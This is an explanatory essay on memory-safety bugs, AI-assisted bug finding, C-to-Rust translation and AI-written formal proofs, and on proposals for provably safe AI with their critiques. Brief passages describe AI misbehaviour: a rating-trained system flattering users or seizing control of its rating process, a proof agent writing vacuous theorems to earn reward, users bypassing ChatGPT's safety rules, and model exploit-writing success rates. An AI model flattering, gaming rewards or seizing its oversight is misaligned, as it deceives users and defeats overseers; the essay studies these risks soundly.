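The best-known failure of this type made part of the web unavailable on 18 November 2025. Cloudflare, whose servers pass traffic between many websites and their visitors, explained the outage the same day. Its engineers had changed the permissions in a database. As a result, a query that listed the characteristics used to recognize bots returned many of them twice, and the file built from the list doubled in size. Cloudflare sent this file to its servers worldwide.

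The server software, written in Rust, had room for 200 characteristics, far more than the 60 or so in normal use. The new file exceeded the limit, and the function that loaded it correctly returned an error. But the calling code used `unwrap`, which takes the result if there is one and panics if there is an error. The programmer had evidently assumed that loading the file could not fail. The software panicked, and visitors saw error pages for about three hours until engineers replaced the file.

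Rust's memory-safety guarantee held. A careless C program might have written the extra entries past the end of its array, with unpredictable results. The Rust program stopped instead, but websites still went down. An older version of Cloudflare's software kept running but rated every visitor as a bot, so websites that used it and blocked bots turned real people away.

Some programmers blamed `unwrap`, and a rule against it in such code would have forced somebody to decide what should happen when the file fails to load. The server could keep using the previous file, switch off bot detection or refuse all traffic. The compiler can't choose among these, because the right choice depends on what the customers need. Cloudflare said it would start checking its own configuration files as strictly as files from users, and would add more switches for turning off a faulty feature everywhere at once.

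## AI that finds old bugs, translates C and proves code safe

AI models now find flaws in old C and C++ much faster than people used to, which makes Android's policy of leaving such code in place riskier. But models also make that code easier to secure, since they can translate C into Rust and write formal proofs about programs that nobody wants to rewrite.

### A 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg

Many programs that play video rely on FFmpeg, a library written mostly in C. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a 16-year-old memory error in FFmpeg's code for H.264, a very common video format.

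An H.264 frame consists of one or more slices. FFmpeg keeps a table that records which slice each small block of the picture belongs to, and uses 65,535 to mean "no slice". Ordinary video has a few slices per frame, but an attacker can build a frame with 65,536 of them, numbered from zero. The last slice is then number 65,535, so the decoder treats the empty space beyond the picture's edge as part of that slice and writes outside its allocated memory.

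Automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without exposing the error. A fuzzer that varies its inputs more or less at random will almost never produce a frame with 65,536 slices. But someone reading the code can see, without having to guess an input, that the slice counter has a larger range than the table. Anthropic thought this flaw would be hard to exploit because it lets an attacker write only a few bytes.

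FFmpeg's developers made the mistake behind the flaw in 2003, but it became a vulnerability only in 2010, when they reorganized the code around it. This history also complicates the idea that old code gets safer if people leave it alone.

### Mozilla's Firefox campaign

For many years, Mozilla's developers had fuzzed Firefox and paid outsiders for bug reports. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 still found 22 vulnerabilities in the browser in two weeks, 14 of them high-severity. Mozilla then tried a later model, Mythos Preview. Firefox 150, released in April, fixed 271 vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had identified, and Mozilla rated 180 of them high-severity.

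One of the bugs, which was 20 years old, was in the code for XSLT, a language for transforming documents. Looking up an entry in a table could cause the program to move the table to a larger block of memory and free the old block while still holding a pointer into it. This is the same mistake as in the Rust vector example, and Rust's compiler would have rejected it in safe code.

### Can patching use up the flaws?

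Mozilla argued from this that defenders can now hope to find all the flaws in a browser, since their number is finite. A vendor has some advantages over an attacker, because it can run the model before each release and fix hundreds of flaws in a single update.

The lifetime model supports only part of this. An AI tool that cut the average lifetime of a flaw from 2.5 years to three months would reduce the hidden flaws in the earlier example from 2,500 to 250, which is a big gain for users. But the developers would still have 1,000 flaws to fix every year unless they also used the tool before release. If they did that reliably, the case for changing language would be weaker, because fewer flaws in new C++ would reach users.

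But attackers can use the same models. When Anthropic tested how well its models could turn flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits, Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. The test left out the browser's sandbox, so these were not complete attacks on Firefox users. Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected organizations, which gave defenders a head start until other developers had models as good. Attackers can also learn from each fix to an open-source program where the flaw was, and use a model to work backwards from the fix to an attack on people who have not updated.

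Whether attackers or defenders gain more probably depends on the software. Firefox updates itself, and Mozilla has paid staff to handle many bug reports. Many small libraries have neither automatic updates nor paid staff. Bradley and Sastry's *The Great Refactor* gives the example of Dnsmasq, a network program in many home routers. It had one main maintainer in 2017, when several buffer overflows were disclosed that let attackers run code on those routers. A model could help that maintainer find the next overflow, but router owners would still have to install the fix, and many never do. For such software, easier bug-finding is likely to help attackers more than defenders, and it makes more sense to remove the whole class of flaw before release.

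### Google's rewrite of giflib

The usual objection to removing memory-unsafe code is the cost of rewriting it. Google's security team tested whether AI could reduce that cost by translating giflib, a small C library that reads and writes GIF images. GIFs often come from strangers, which makes a C parser a natural target for attackers. Google's *Scaling Memory Safety* presents the project as a way to deal with C and C++ dependencies, outside libraries that a company's programs rely on.

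The Rust version of giflib first has to offer the same functions and data layout as the C version, because existing programs call those functions by name and read the data structures directly. To benefit from Rust, the translation also has to reorganize the data so that it has clear owners. A literal translation would keep C's raw pointers and put most of the code in unsafe blocks, where the compiler could not check that the code uses memory safely.

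The next problem is to find out whether the new code does the same thing as the old. Google used differential fuzzing, which works like this:

```text
for each generated file:
    old = result from the C library
    new = result from the Rust library
    if old and new differ, save the file for inspection
```

An ordinary fuzzer detects little except crashes. A differential fuzzer also detects a single wrong pixel in a picture, because it compares each output with the old library's. The old library's output serves as the right answer for every input, so nobody has to write down what a GIF decoder should do.

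This works only where the old answer is right. Suppose a damaged file declares four colours but contains a pixel with colour number 9. A careless C decoder might read past the end of its colour table and display whatever was there. Safe Rust would stop at the bounds check. The difference is an improvement, but somebody still has to decide whether the new decoder should reject the file or draw the pixel in black, and some program may depend on the old behaviour. The method also checks only what the tester compares. Mozilla's engineers lost a privacy check in their Rust rewrite, and comparing how pages looked would have caught the mistake only if the test pages had included visited links.

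InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026) reports that the Rust version of giflib ran as fast as the C version, but that the project also showed that AI translations need continuing human oversight. The result is encouraging for a small library with a well-defined job. It is weaker evidence about a browser engine or a kernel, where many results depend on timing and the state of other components, so a tester cannot simply feed in a file and compare two outputs.

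### TRACTOR and the Great Refactor

In 2024 DARPA, the US defence research agency, began TRACTOR ("Translating All C to Rust"), a programme to automate such translation in general. It funds research teams that combine AI with older methods of analysing programs. The goal is Rust that a skilled programmer might have written by hand. DARPA does not seem to have published a total cost, or results that show how close the teams have come.

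In an essay for the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, Bradley and Sastry propose a non-profit organization that would use existing tools to translate 100 million lines of important open-source code before 2030. It would cost $100 million, or a dollar a line. They suggest that the US government pay $50 million to $75 million over five years and that technology companies contribute 30 to 40 per cent of the total. The organization would choose widely used libraries with few maintainers, check each translation against the original, and then persuade people to switch to it. There is no public sign that anyone has funded the plan.

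Its expected savings are $2 billion. To get this figure, Bradley and Sastry assume that attackers exploit 0.5 per cent of vulnerabilities at an average cost of $4.8 million per incident, and that each vulnerability also costs $3,000 to fix. A vulnerability that never exists therefore saves

$$0.005 \times \$4{,}800{,}000 + \$3{,}000 = \$27{,}000$$

At that price, saving $2 billion would require about 74,000 memory flaws in the 100 million lines, or 740 per million. That is close to Google's figure of 1,000 per million for C and C++ in Android, which is almost certainly too high for average code. But the plan would pay for itself at 37 flaws per million lines, provided that people adopted the new libraries.

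The amount of human work is a bigger concern than the savings. Bradley and Sastry write that review, not translation, is now the main bottleneck, and their organization would employ only tens of people. If 50 of them reviewed code full-time for three years, each would have to review about 2,700 lines every working day. They would have to rely on the compiler and differential fuzzing to check most of the code, and closely read only the unsafe blocks and the cases where the old and new versions behave differently.

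Runtime Verification, a company that sells verification services, has tried to reduce the need for review by adding a proof. Its engineers took C code from the Linux kernel that had contained CVE-2024-53104, a flaw in the driver for USB cameras that let the kernel write past the end of a block of memory. They rewrote the code in Rust and used a tool called Aeneas to convert the Rust into Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Lean has checked a proof of the central part, which concerns the flaw itself, but the full theorem still depends on four smaller results that the team has not proved.

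### What Anthropic and Theorem proved

An owner of old C code may be able to prove it safe instead of translating it. Formal verification means stating exactly what a program must or must not do and then proving that it complies, with a computer checking each step. The best-known example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel with about 8,700 lines of C and a proof that it follows its specification on every input. That proof took experts years, and few other projects could devote that much work to a proof.

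Language models are well suited to writing proofs, even though they make things up. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that an invalid proof does no harm, because the checker rejects it and the model has to try again. The checker is also a small program, so people can examine it far more thoroughly than they could examine the proofs.

In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a verification start-up, published the largest demonstration so far. They started from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that continuously fuzzes open-source libraries. For each library, programmers have written one or more short entry points for the fuzzer to call, much like this:

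```c
int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
    Image *image = decode(data, size);
    free_image(image);
    return 0;
}
```

Anthropic and Theorem expressed the expectation behind such a test as a mathematical statement that, for every input under 64 MB, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check written into the code by its programmers). A proof covers all of these inputs, while a fuzzer could try only a tiny fraction of them, because the number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits.

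Claude wrote the proofs, and the kernel of the proof checker Rocq (formerly Coq) verified them. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the work took a few weeks and covered 239 entry points in 123 libraries. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts the total at about 180 million lines of proof. A program with 18,000 machine instructions needed roughly 600,000 lines, or about 33 per instruction. People will never read most of these lines, and they don't need to as long as the checker is sound.

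The attempt to prove the code safe also exposed hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. Claude wrote fixes for these errors, so some of the proofs apply to a repaired version of a library, which protects users only after they install it. Claude found no proof for some entry points, and Anthropic is publishing the unproved statements along with many of the finished proofs.

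The guarantee has other limits. The proofs cover about two entry points per library, which leaves some code out because a library can contain many functions that those entry points never call. They also assume a single-threaded program with a fixed amount of memory and all its libraries built in, so they do not cover data races or problems with libraries loaded while the program runs. The proofs rely on a mathematical model of Linux and of RISC-V, an open processor design much less common than those in ordinary phones and PCs. A compiler produces different instructions for those more common processors, so the proofs don't automatically carry over to them. The proofs are still strong evidence about the C code, because most memory errors in C do not depend on the processor.

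*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof of this kind for a complete Linux program on x86, the usual processor design in PCs and servers. Zellic and V12 believe it is the first such proof to be published. x86 instructions are notably harder to model than RISC-V instructions. The companies have begun with one program and are trying to make the method reusable.

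### An overflow beneath a verified program

All these teams prove things about machine code, even though source code is much shorter. They do this mainly to shrink the trusted base, the parts that must be correct for a guarantee to hold. A proof about source code applies to the program people run only if the compiler and supporting libraries are also correct.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an experiment from spring 2026 in which a researcher had Claude attack lean-zip, a version of the compression library zlib. Ten AI agents had written lean-zip in Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof language. They had also proved that compressing any data smaller than 1 gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original data. Before the attack, the researcher removed the proofs and documentation so that Claude would not learn that the code was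 verified and give up.

Over about 19 hours, Claude ran 16 fuzzers in parallel and made 105 million attempts. It found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program uses to manage memory.

The runtime stores an array of $n$ bytes with a 24-byte header, so it asks the system for $24 + n$ bytes. An attacker can send a ZIP archive of only 156 bytes that claims to contain a file of $2^{64} - 1$ bytes. The sum is then

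$$24 + (2^{64} - 1) = 2^{64} + 23$$

A 64-bit number cannot hold $2^{64}$, so the computer keeps only the remainder, 23. The runtime allocates 23 bytes and then tries to read an enormous file into them. Every version of Lean 4 up to that point had this flaw, and the researcher reported it to Lean's developers.

The proof about compression was still valid, since it describes a mathematical function that is correct. The running program was vulnerable because it depended on C++ runtime code that the proof did not cover. A proof about the compiled program would have had to cover the runtime as well, and it would have failed at the overflow. Even then, the hardware, the operating system and the model of both would remain in the trusted base.

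Claude's other discovery was a simpler bug in lean-zip's code for reading ZIP archives, which no proof covered. This code also accepted the false file size, tried to reserve several exabytes of memory and crashed. People who hear that a program is "formally verified" may assume that the proof covers all of it. This is one reason Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is wary of the phrase, though he is optimistic about the method.

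### Why the specification is now the harder part

The lean-zip theorem has another weakness, which has nothing to do with the runtime. These two functions would satisfy it perfectly:

```text
compress(data)   = data
decompress(data) = data
```

They return the original data every time, but they compress nothing, and no other zlib program could read their output. A checker would still accept the theorem for this useless version. The agents also proved other properties of lean-zip, so this is not a criticism of the program. Anthropic's team proved something stronger about the zlib code in the Linux kernel by having Claude show that it follows RFC 1950, the published definition of the format. That was possible because people had already written that definition.

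Most programs have no written specification. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives the example of a queue shared by several threads. Before anyone can prove the queue correct, someone has to decide whether items must come out in the order they went in, whether the system can run out of memory, and which operations other threads can interrupt. A model can prove that the code meets whichever specification it is given, including one the programmer did not intend.

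AI has so far done badly when asked to write the specification too. Tolmach and Klaus describe a test in which researchers asked Claude to model the part of the database etcd that keeps its copies in agreement. Claude reproduced a textbook description of Raft, the underlying algorithm. The description passed every check but had little to do with etcd's code. Across leading models, such specifications scored nearly 100 per cent for correct syntax but about 46 per cent for agreement with the real program. In another study, Lean accepted 89.5 per cent of an AI agent's mathematical statements, but only 60.5 per cent had the intended meaning.

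Some of these errors are hard to spot. Researchers gave one AI tool a false argument to translate into Lean: if $3^x = 5$, then $3^{x+2} = 51$. The right answer is $9 \times 5 = 45$. The tool declared $x$ to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies $3^x = 5$, and anything follows from an impossible assumption. Lean would accept a proof of the false claim. An AI agent rewarded for finishing proofs has an incentive to write statements like this, because they are easier to prove than accurate ones.

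Tolmach and Klaus work for Runtime Verification, so they have an interest in showing that customers still need experts. But the figures come from other people's research, and Anthropic's own choices also support their argument. Its team avoided most of the difficulty by using tests that programmers had already written and the same requirement for every library, that it must not crash or misuse memory. This let the team cover 123 libraries in weeks, but it also means that an image decoder could return a blank picture for every file and still pass.

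Where no such ready-made requirement exists, people can at least test the specification. Anthropic's team had a model write a Rust interpreter for part of the Python language and prove that it matched a formal description of how Python behaves. To check that the description itself was right, they used differential fuzzing again, running more than 1.7 million random programs through both the new interpreter and CPython, the standard one. The results agreed in 99.95 per cent of cases, and the remaining 850 or so were known edge cases.

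Google DeepMind kept people in charge of the specification when it verified the code behind the messaging app Signal. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) report that AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof that the code has properties such as keeping messages secret and identifying the sender correctly. The proofs cover the machine code for Arm's 64-bit processors, the kind in most phones. They depend on about 26,000 lines that no checker can verify, which describe the processor and define "secret" and "correctly". An expert assessing whether Signal is secure has to read those lines carefully, but doesn't have to read the proofs. An AI agent drafted the specifications under human guidance, and the proof-writing agents could not change them.

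## Proposals for AI that is safe by construction, and the objections

The Signal proofs depend on an exact definition of "secret". To prove that an AI system is safe, someone would have to define which of its actions are harmful and predict their consequences. Since 2017 several researchers have argued that designers should work towards such proofs. Critics think they are impossible for the dangers that matter most.

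### What alignment involves

Alignment, or getting an AI system to do what its designers intend, is hard partly because nobody writes a modern system's behaviour line by line. Developers choose the data and the scoring, and a training program adjusts the billions of numbers that make up a language model, first until the model predicts text well and then until its answers score highly with human or automatic judges.

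*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways that training an AI system to maximise a score can go wrong. The score may differ from what the designers wanted. For instance, a chatbot scored on how much people like its answers may learn to flatter them. Or the score may be right, but the system learns another goal that produced the same behaviour in training. A system that has learned to seek high ratings, for example, might one day get them by taking control of the rating process.

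Developers test for such failures with red teams, the AI industry's version of the Air Force's tiger teams. Red teams try to provoke bad behaviour, which the developers then train away. OpenAI's testers spent months on ChatGPT, but users got around its safety rules within a day of its release. Anderson's 1972 objection applies here too, because a red team can miss failures that exist.

### Security mindset

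In November 2017, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published two dialogues by its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky on what AI researchers could learn from computer security. The first, *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, takes the term "security mindset" from Schneier and distinguishes it from "ordinary paranoia". An ordinary paranoid imagines attacks and blocks each one, while someone with a security mindset looks for the assumptions a system's safety depends on and redesigns the system to need fewer of them.

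Yudkowsky's example is a file of passwords. An ordinary paranoid encrypts the file and hides the key elsewhere on the disk. But the computer can still recover the passwords, so an attacker may be able to make it do so. Hiding seven keys is hardly better than hiding one, since an attacker who can read the disk will probably find them all. The better design stores only a hash of each password, which is the output of a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The designer then no longer has to assume that nobody can read the file. When a user logs in, the computer hashes what they typed and compares the result with the stored hash.

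Ordinary testing is a poor way to check such assumptions. A one-kilobyte input can take about $10^{2400}$ forms. Suppose that $10^{100}$ of them make a program misbehave. A tester who tried a billion random inputs a second would almost certainly not find one before the end of the universe, but someone who understands the program may be able to construct one. The video frame with 65,536 slices that broke FFmpeg was an input of this kind. Yudkowsky argues that the danger comes from any process that searches hard for particular outcomes, hostile or not, and a powerful AI would be such a process.

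Yudkowsky gives an example from a conversation about an AI that might improve itself overnight with nobody watching. When the other person doubted that it could improve so fast, Yudkowsky replied that a designer shouldn't have to guess. The system should measure its own improvement and pause at a set limit until a programmer approves. This is safe however fast the AI improves, as long as the measurement and the pause work. Similarly, operators should list the methods an AI may use instead of trying to forbid every dangerous one.

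This is close to the reasoning behind Hoare's bounds check, which catches a bad index whatever mistake produced it. LessWrong's *Security Mindset* page states the standard more formally, saying that a good security argument has few assumptions, each very certain, and ends in a meaningful guarantee. Designers can use this standard to judge a proposal, but it doesn't explain how to build an aligned AI.

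In the second dialogue, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, Yudkowsky argues that nobody can add security to a finished system. He expects a robust version of a novel project to take at least 50 per cent or two years longer than a careless one, whichever is less. He also writes that no language will ever make it "the least bit difficult to write bad programs". Rust's record counts against part of this, since it is quite difficult to write a use-after-free in safe Rust, and Google's Rust changes passed review faster than its C++ changes. But Rust still accepts a program that deletes its own database, so he is right about bad programs in general.

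A commenter who had worked in fraud prevention asked whether lax security is a mistake for most companies, since a bank can repay stolen money and treat the loss as a running cost. Yudkowsky had largely granted this, writing that it makes sense to fix bugs as they appear if a software failure destroys nothing important. The security mindset is for systems whose first serious failure may be irreparable, and people disagree about whether AI is one of them.

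### Provably safe systems

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes basing the control of AI on mathematical proof. However intelligent an AI becomes, it cannot produce a valid proof of a false statement, so people need to trust only the proof checker. A checker for the proof language Metamath has just 300 lines of Python.

Tegmark and Omohundro's main tool is proof-carrying code, which George Necula introduced in a 1998 thesis. A program comes with a proof that it meets some requirement, and the computer checks the proof before running it. Tegmark and Omohundro would extend this to physical machines, using tamper-resistant chips that block any action without a valid proof. They give the example of terrorists who want an AI to help them make a virus. The chips in the data centre would not run an uncertified AI, the DNA synthesizer would not build a sequence without a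 proof of safety, and the drones meant to spread the virus would not take off.

Finding the proofs takes the most computation, because the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length. If a proof needs 40 yes-or-no choices, a blind search has to consider $2^{40}$, or about a trillion, candidates. Splitting the problem into two independent halves of 20 choices each shrinks the search to $2^{20} + 2^{20}$, or about two million. Tegmark and Omohundro expected AI to become good at finding such splits, as human programmers are when they divide a program into functions.

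More controversially, they expect that the powerful AI systems people deploy will mostly not be neural networks, whose workings look too messy to verify. Neural networks are very good at learning, but once training has found a good algorithm, ordinary code could run it just as well. Other AI tools would extract the algorithm from the network, rewrite it as code and prove the code correct. In a later talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark described an automated system that had done this for a small network trained to add numbers. It produced a Python program and proved in Dafny, a language for verified software, that the program adds any numbers correctly, including numbers outside the training set. He called it a toy example, and addition is an easy case because the right algorithm and specification are already known.

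The paper's subtitle calls this "the only path to controllable AGI", where AGI means AI with general abilities at human level or above. The argument for "only" relies on Gödel's completeness theorem, which implies that a statement has a proof if it is true in every case that fits the axioms. So if a safety property has no proof, some case violates it, and a capable enough adversary may find that case.

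The theorem is sound, but it does not fully support the subtitle. It guarantees that a proof exists, but the proof may be too long to find or check. A computer with one gigabyte of memory has $2^{8{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ possible states, and in the worst case a proof might have to handle an enormous number of them separately. The theorem also applies only to what the axioms describe, so if they leave out some fact about the world, a system with a valid proof can still do harm.

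### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple's 17-person team, which included Tegmark, Omohundro and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, turned this into a more general framework. They call an AI system "guaranteed safe" if it has a quantitative safety guarantee based on three components.

The **world model** is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect the world. The **safety specification** states which effects are acceptable. The **verifier** shows that the system, or each of its outputs, meets the specification if the world model is right. The AI can remain a black box, because the verifier can reject an output without information about how the AI produced it.

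The guarantee doesn't have to be absolute. It may be an upper limit on the probability of harm, and the world model can include its own uncertainty. Suppose that a verifier has proved a plan safe for $n$ steps, and that the chance of the model being wrong is at most $\epsilon$ at each step. Then the plan is safe in the real world with a probability of at least

$$(1-\epsilon)^n$$

If $\epsilon$ is one in a million, a plan of 1,000 steps is at least 99.9 per cent safe. If $\epsilon$ is one in a thousand, the lower bound is only 37 per cent, even though the proof is just as valid. This is one reason Dalrymple and colleagues suggest certifying a system for a limited time and then verifying it again. They also suggest monitoring the world for signs that the model is wrong and keeping a simpler backup system ready to take over.

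"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks possible versions of each component by how much safety they would provide. The scale for verifiers runs from 0 to 10, with fuzzing at levels 4 and 5. A strong guarantee requires at least level 8, where the verifier can quantify how much it has not yet covered. The top level for specifications is one that encodes everything people want in every context, and nobody expects to write such a specification soon.

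One of their examples is the translation of C into Rust by a language model. They give it only in outline, but a small function shows how the components work together. This C code looks up a pixel's colour in an image's colour table:

```c
uint32_t colour(const uint32_t *table, size_t i) {
    return table[i];
}
```

The specification has two parts. The Rust version must return the same colour as the C version wherever the C version's behaviour is defined, and it must never read outside the table. The world model describes which inputs can occur. Suppose it states that `i` is always smaller than the number of colours, and the language model proposes this:

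```rust
fn colour(table: &[u32], i: usize) -> u32 {
    unsafe { *table.get_unchecked(i) }
}
```

The verifier accepts the program because an unchecked read is harmless if the index is always in range, as it is in the world model. But images can come from untrusted sources, and a malicious file can declare four colours and then refer to colour number 9. The proof is valid, but the program is still vulnerable because the world model wrongly excludes such files.

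If someone corrects the world model to allow any `i`, the verifier rejects the unsafe version. The language model could then propose `table[i]`, which Rust checks at run time. That meets the specification, but an attacker can now make the program panic. If the specification also forbids panics, the verifier rejects this too, and the language model has to try something like `table.get(i).copied().unwrap_or(0)`, which returns 0 for a colour that doesn't exist. Each repair depended on a person noticing something missing from the world model or the specification, which the verifier could not detect.

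Here the world model is a single statement about `i`, while in the framework's other examples it covers traffic, the human body or the Earth's climate.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

The largest public test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It was designed by David Dalrymple, who writes as "davidad", and has been running since mid-2024. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work, such as balancing a power grid, behind a "gatekeeper" that lets through only verified outputs. If that worked, governments and companies might agree to deploy powerful AI only behind such gatekeepers.

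In November 2025 the programme cancelled a planned competition to choose a team that would train specialized AI to build the models and proofs. ARIA (2025) explained in an interview that general-purpose AI was improving so fast that it would probably soon have most of these skills. The £18 million for this work went instead to software tools that any AI can use.

The other change was less welcome. Nora Ammann, who took over as director with Dalrymple as technical adviser, writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme had also assumed that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, but they did. The programme dropped a planned round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. It is now spending £22 million on eight projects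 to prove properties of widely used software and hardware, including code on millions of Android devices and systems for containing AI agents.

The programme was meant to make AI safe by proof, but it now spends more than a third of its budget on using AI to do the same for software. Ammann still sees this as a route to safer AI, because secure infrastructure limits the damage an AI can do. The programme ends in late 2027, leaving little time to return to the original goal.

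### Five conditions from the software record

Five features of memory errors seem to have made it possible to remove them as a class. This list is an inference from the record of Rust and of Google's defence against cross-site scripting, not an established theory.

1. **The definition does not depend on the program's purpose.** A write past the end of an array is an error in a browser and in a bank, so language designers could write the rule once for everybody.
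2. **The check is mechanical and local.** Rust's compiler checks each function separately, and run-time checks cover most of the rest.
3. **The exceptions are few and marked.** Unsafe blocks make up a small part of Android's Rust and direct reviewers to the modules that need close reading.
4. **New work can adopt the method first.** Android's counts fell although most of the old C and C++ stayed.
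5. **People can count the outcome.** Google could watch Android's yearly number of memory flaws fall.

The first two conditions have the best support. Android's other flaws, such as missing permission checks, were just as easy to count and also arose in new code. But the right permissions depend on what a program is for, and these other flaws seem to have become more common while memory errors fell. The fourth condition looks less essential, since Google also moved large existing applications to its strict templates and saw reports of cross-site scripting fall. The fifth gave vendors a reason to act and a way to tell whether they had succeeded, though it doesn't itself remove any flaws.

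### Harm has no exact definition

Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) is the most detailed case against these proposals. One of his examples is a chatbot that must never produce misinformation. A genuine photograph can mislead people when presented out of context, so whether it is misinformation depends on who sees it, where, and what they already believe, and can't be determined from the photograph alone.

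Dalrymple and colleagues concede much of this, writing that "harm" is vague and that people dispute its borderline cases. A designer could instead require that an AI never give advice it believes to be harmful, but checking this requires a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network. Measurable substitutes for harm are subject to Goodhart's law, because a measure that tracks harm well in ordinary use may stop tracking it once a powerful system optimizes against it. Memory safety doesn't have this problem, since nothing an attacker does changes what counts as a buffer overflow.

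They first reply that every approach to alignment needs some statement of what the AI should do, so the difficulty isn't special to theirs. That is true, but an error in the statement matters more when a proof depends on it, because the proof makes the result look certain even when the specification is rough. Developers who train a model on equally rough human ratings know that the result is rough.

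The better reply is to specify less. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a computer that nobody can log in to without valid credentials, a DNA synthesizer that can't make certain pathogens, and AI chips that stop working outside a permitted area. A commenter on Dickson's essay objected that Dickson had attacked a much more ambitious proposal. Specifying the whole system instead of its parts can also help. Nobody can define exactly what it means to recognize a pedestrian in every possible image, but a rule that a self-driving car must not hit one is much easier to state.

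Narrow specifications come much closer to the first condition, but they cover only what somebody thought to include. A synthesizer that is programmed to block a list of known pathogens will still make a new pathogen that an AI has designed. Yudkowsky would advise listing the permitted sequences instead, which is safer but would frustrate biologists, who often need sequences that nobody has made before. Rust's compiler also rejects some harmless programs, but programmers tolerate this because they can usually rewrite the program or use an unsafe block. It is less clear what a biologist would do about a rejected sequence.

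### A proof covers the model, not the world

Dickson mainly objects that people can prove things about symbols but not about physical objects. NASA's engineers used a formal tool to check the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The tool covered bugs in the code, but not hardware faults such as a bad transistor, or the landing itself. By the figures Dickson cites, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for roughly a fifth of the risk. Perfect software would therefore cut the failure rate from about 50 per cent to 40.

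Biology is much harder to model than a landing. Dickson argues that predicting exactly what an unknown virus would do to a person would require simulating the virus and the body together for years. In 2022 a leading research group simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complex. The model would also need initial data about a real body. Google's researchers needed 1.4 petabytes to map about a millionth of a human brain, so a whole brain would take 1.4 million petabytes at that rate. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, another critic, said in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that such proposals would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

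Similar doubts predate the recent proposals. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who thought that a proof of an AI's safety might become irrelevant when physicists next revised their theories. This is probably the least serious problem, since, as Dalrymple and colleagues point out, current physics is extremely accurate for everything an AI on Earth is likely to do. A more serious problem is that nobody can calculate what physics implies for a cell, let alone a person.

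The framework's defenders answer that a world model doesn't have to be exact. Martinez Suñe, who now works on the ARIA programme, objected that Dickson had wrongly described the goal as a failure rate of zero, when a specification can set a limit on the probability of harm. A model can also be deliberately cautious. It can include everything a pedestrian could do, such as stepping off the kerb at any moment, instead of predicting what the pedestrian will do. The verifier then has to show that the car is safe in every case. Engineers can make this work for a car because there is a limit to how fast a pedestrian can move.

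The approach works much less well when the AI talks to people. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply by one of the framework's co-authors, lists AI systems that could exploit human psychology among its targets. A commenter on the reply asked how anyone could build a cautious model of human psychology. If the model allows any reaction to a message, the verifier has to block every message. If it rules out some reactions, somebody has to know that those reactions are impossible, which no psychologist does.

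Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans, the world must be predictable enough to model accurately. But an AI with a harmful plan has to predict only the events that its plan depends on, while a safety proof has to cover every plan the AI might choose. The AI's knowledge may also be stored in a network that nobody can interpret, and the team accepts that a model of human behaviour may have to give up either accuracy or clarity.

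Another commenter on the reply thought that planning for monitoring was inconsistent with claiming a guarantee. The two are consistent, because the guarantee holds only while the world model is right, and the monitoring is meant to detect when it isn't. Android's engineers kept Scudo under their Rust code for much the same reason.

### Trained networks have no lines to check

Rust's compiler works on text that a programmer has divided into functions and labelled with types, so it can reject one line and accept the rest. A trained network has no such structure. The information that leads a model to give a dangerous answer may be spread over millions of numbers that also help it give good ones, so a reviewer has no small marked section to check and must treat the whole network like one of Rust's unsafe blocks.

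Tegmark and Omohundro propose extracting readable code from the network, but they worry that an AI may need human-level intelligence to turn what it has learned into code, and by then it might be too late. They hope that separate tools for examining networks will be able to extract the code sooner. Code is much harder to extract from a network that writes essays than from one that adds numbers, and some of what a large model has learned may have no compact form as code.

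Dalrymple and colleagues avoid the problem by checking the network's output. This is closer to Hoare's bounds check than to Rust's compiler, because a bounds check lets the program calculate any index and tests it before use. The approach suits outputs such as a piece of code or a setting for a power station, which give a verifier something definite to examine.

Researchers can also prove some things about how a network that controls a machine will behave without understanding the network itself. Ammann's plan relies partly on certificates. The classic example is the Lyapunov function, which assigns a number to every state of a system, like the height of a ball in a bowl. If the number never rises from one step to the next, a system that starts low in the bowl can't climb out, regardless of how the controller works internally. An AI can search for a suitable function, and a much simpler program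 can check it. But the proof requires equations for how the machine moves, and no such equations exist for a conversation.

### Cost, timing and adoption

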